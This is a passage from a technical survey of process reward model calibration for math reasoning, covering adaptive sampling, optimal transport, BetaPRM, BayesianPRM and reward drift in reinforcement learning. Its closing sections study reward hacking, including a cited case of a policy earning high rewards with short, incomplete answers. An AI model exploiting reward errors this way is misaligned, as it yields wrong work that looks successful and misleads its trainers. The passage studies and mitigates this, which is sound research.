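| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% | 96% |

On MATH500, adaptive sampling saved 36% to 77% of the samples across the six policies and lost 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy. With the original scores, it drew about one sample per problem, so it gained almost nothing over a single attempt. That baseline is rather weak, because the reward model was trained to score written steps, but the system sets the budget before the policy has written any.

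On AIME, the corrected scores saved at most 9% of the samples, since nearly every problem needed the maximum number. The drop in accuracy from 26.7% to 18.0% is too large to be explained by using 4% fewer samples. With 60 problems, each one changes the accuracy by 1.7 points. The results also clearly vary between runs, since Llama-3.2-1B used all 64 samples on every problem under the adaptive method and still got a different accuracy than under the fixed method.

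In beam search, adapting the number of extensions per partial solution sometimes improved accuracy as well as saving computation. R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 82.8% to 87.4% with 37% of the usual budget. This fits the earlier finding that extra candidates give a reward model more chances to make a large scoring error. For the weakest policy, the method saved only 1% of the computation.

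### Learning the whole distribution

A quantile layer has to fix its quantiles before training, and because it learns them separately, it can predict an 80% quantile lower than its 70% quantile. Ma and colleagues avoid both problems with conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport moves one distribution onto another in the way that minimizes the average squared distance moved. For single numbers, this means matching them in order. If three raw scores are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and three measured success rates are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the map sends 0.7 to 0.1, 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.8.

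"Conditional" means that the map changes with the reward model's internal state. The map is the gradient of a neural network that is convex in the score. The gradient of a convex function never decreases, so the quantiles cannot cross. A user can ask for any quantile without retraining.

The method can also set a budget from the whole distribution by averaging the chance of at least one success over many quantiles. The table again uses the two kinds of problem with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a target of 95%.

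| Basis for the budget | Samples | Success on the hard kind | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 0.5 | 5 | 41% | 70% |
| Whole distribution | 22 | 90% | 95% |
| 10% quantile, 0.1 | 29 | 95% | 98% |

With Zhang and colleagues' reward model, the method lowered ECE by an average of 70% on MATH problems and 52% on AIME. A quantile layer trained for comparison lowered it by 47% and 25%. The MATH figures include questions from the training data, so the AIME figures are the better test. The comparison may also understate how well quantile regression works. In Park and colleagues' own results, the corrected ECE on AIME was below 0.1 for all six policies, while optimal transport left it between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of them. The two papers report different errors even for the uncorrected scores, so their figures are not directly comparable.

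For adaptive sampling, the paper reports that the two strongest policies on MATH500 came close to their best accuracy with about 10% of the maximum budget.

The correction failed with Wang and colleagues' reward model. On AIME, it made ECE 48% worse on average, and for one policy ECE rose from 0.22 to 0.54. The quantile layer did even worse. Ma and colleagues explain that their method depends on how well the original reward model ranks solutions and is sensitive to differences between the training and test problems.

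Wang and colleagues' reward model was also better calibrated before correction, with an average ECE of about 0.35 on AIME, compared with 0.66 for Zhang and colleagues'. One would expect this, because Wang and colleagues' labels came from rollouts alone, but the two reward models differ in many other ways, including the base model and the training problems.

### Representing how certain a label is

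One success in two rollouts and four in eight both give a soft label of 0.5, so cross-entropy with soft labels treats them identically, although the second is better evidence. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains on the counts instead. Its reward model, BetaPRM, predicts a distribution over the success probability, with mean μ and concentration κ. A high κ means the distribution is narrow around the mean. The loss is the negative log-probability of the observed count under this distribution.

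The table shows that probability for two predictions with a mean of 0.5. When κ is 2, every success probability is equally likely, while when κ is 20, most of the distribution lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Rollout result | κ = 2 | κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 2 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 4 successes in 8 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 8 successes in 8 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Four successes in eight favour the narrow prediction around 0.5 by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.4 for one success in two, so the larger sample trains the model more strongly towards confidence. Eight successes in eight are strong evidence against that prediction.

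The experiments do not test this advantage, because every training label came from 16 rollouts. When the number of rollouts is fixed, κ instead reflects how much the probability of success varies among steps that look alike. If all these steps have a success probability of 0.5, the counts cluster around eight and κ can be high. If half have a probability of 0.9 and half 0.1, most counts are near the extremes and κ must be low. This difference is also useful information, but a single score would be 0.5 in both cases.

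Li and colleagues compared BetaPRM with a reward model trained on ordinary soft labels from the same rollouts, using each to choose among 16 solutions to mathematics problems with pictures. BetaPRM's average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher, depending on the base model. But it also used a different selection rule, which lowers a solution's score for each very uncertain step, so the gain may not come entirely from the training loss. The two models were about equally good at finding wrong steps.

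The uncertainty estimates also saved computation. The system generates solutions in small batches and stops when the low estimate of the leading solution's score is above the high estimate for every other solution. Otherwise, it takes another strong solution and rewrites it from a doubtful step onwards. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than generating all 16 solutions and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. Estimating the uncertainty from an ordinary reward model's score instead gave lower accuracy in all eight comparisons and used more tokens in seven.

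### Penalising overestimates

A reward model can be certain and still wrong about the policy that is using it. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

reward − success of the new policy = (reward − success of the labelling policy) + (success of the labelling policy − success of the new policy)

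Suppose the reward model scores a step at 0.75, the policy that supplied the rollouts succeeds from it 70% of the time, and a weaker policy succeeds 40% of the time. The score is then 0.35 too high for the weaker policy, with 0.05 due to the reward model and 0.30 due to the change of policy. In the paper's measurements, errors were centred on zero for problems like those in training, but with a two-billion-parameter policy they shifted towards overestimation.

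BayesianPRM is a model with 20 output heads trained on soft rollout labels. A separate network, trained on a held-out fifth of the data, learns how much weight to give each head at a given step. Each weight is then multiplied by exp(−r/0.05), where r is the head's score, and the reward is the weighted average of the scores. If the network weights two heads equally and they score a step 0.7 and 0.6, the reward is 0.61 instead of 0.65. If they score it 0.9 and 0.3, the reward is almost exactly 0.3.

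The penalty grows with the disagreement between the heads and is zero when they all give the same score. The reward is a weighted average of the heads' scores, so it cannot fall below the lowest one. If all 20 heads score a step at 0.9 because the labelling policy was strong, the reward for that step is still 0.9 under a weaker policy. The penalty therefore corrects for a change of policy only to the extent that the heads disagree.

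The table gives averages over four benchmarks with images. The policy was an eight-billion-parameter model. Majority voting reached 54.3%. The positive Brier score counts only overestimates.

| Reward model | ECE | Positive Brier score | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft labels | 0.257 | 0.195 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.286 | 0.215 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.186 | 0.148 | 56.5% |

BayesianPRM did best on every measure. Results were similar with a second policy, where ECE fell from 0.226 to 0.158 and accuracy rose from 52.2% to 53.1%. The accuracy gains are small compared with the variation between training runs, which was often half a point to one point on a single benchmark. Removing the penalty for high scores lowered performance by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

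In these tests, BetaPRM was less well calibrated than the ordinary reward model but selected slightly better solutions, so a reward model can be better at selection without being better calibrated.

### When training changes the policy

In reinforcement learning, the rewards change the policy, so a reward model that starts out calibrated may not stay calibrated. As the policy improves, its success probability from a given step rises while the learned score stays the same. Because some skills improve faster than others, the scores can also end up ranking steps in the wrong order. Suppose the old policy succeeded from step A 50% of the time and from step B 40% of the time because B leads to a difficult calculation. Once the policy learns that calculation, B may be much better than A, but the reward model still scores A higher.

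Labels for step correctness do not become outdated in this way, but they are still at risk from a more serious problem, which is that training favors overestimated answers.

Suppose 95% of a policy's answers have a true success probability and a reward of 0.6. The other 5% look good and get a reward of 0.9, but succeed only 10% of the time. The ECE is just 0.04. A standard training objective rewards high scores and penalises moving away from the original policy. Its best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), where a smaller β allows more change.

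| | Share of overestimated answers | Average reward | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 0.62 | 58% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 51% | 0.75 | 34% |

The reward goes up while true success falls by about 40%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.41 on the new policy's answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports a real case of a policy exploiting errors in the reward models, which gave high rewards to its short, incomplete answers.

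Temperature scaling the rewards slows this down. At temperature 2, the two rewards become 0.75 and 0.55, the overestimated answers grow to 28% instead of 51%, and true success falls to 46%. But the wrong answers still have the higher reward, so more training pressure would bring the problem back. Correcting it requires new labels on the answers the policy now gives. For success probability, this means repeating the full labelling process with new rollouts from the current policy. A precaution that takes less work is to check a sample of new answers against an answer key and stop training when the average reward and the share of correct answers diverge.

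Reinforcement learning can also use graded rewards without a reward model. For example, *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) based its reward on programming problems on the share of tests the code passed. Results from such a system are evidence about rewards, not about labels for reward models. A program measures the share of tests passed directly, so no student model can learn a teacher's overconfidence. The share is also not a probability of correctness, since code that passes seven tests in ten does not necessarily have a 70% chance of being correct.
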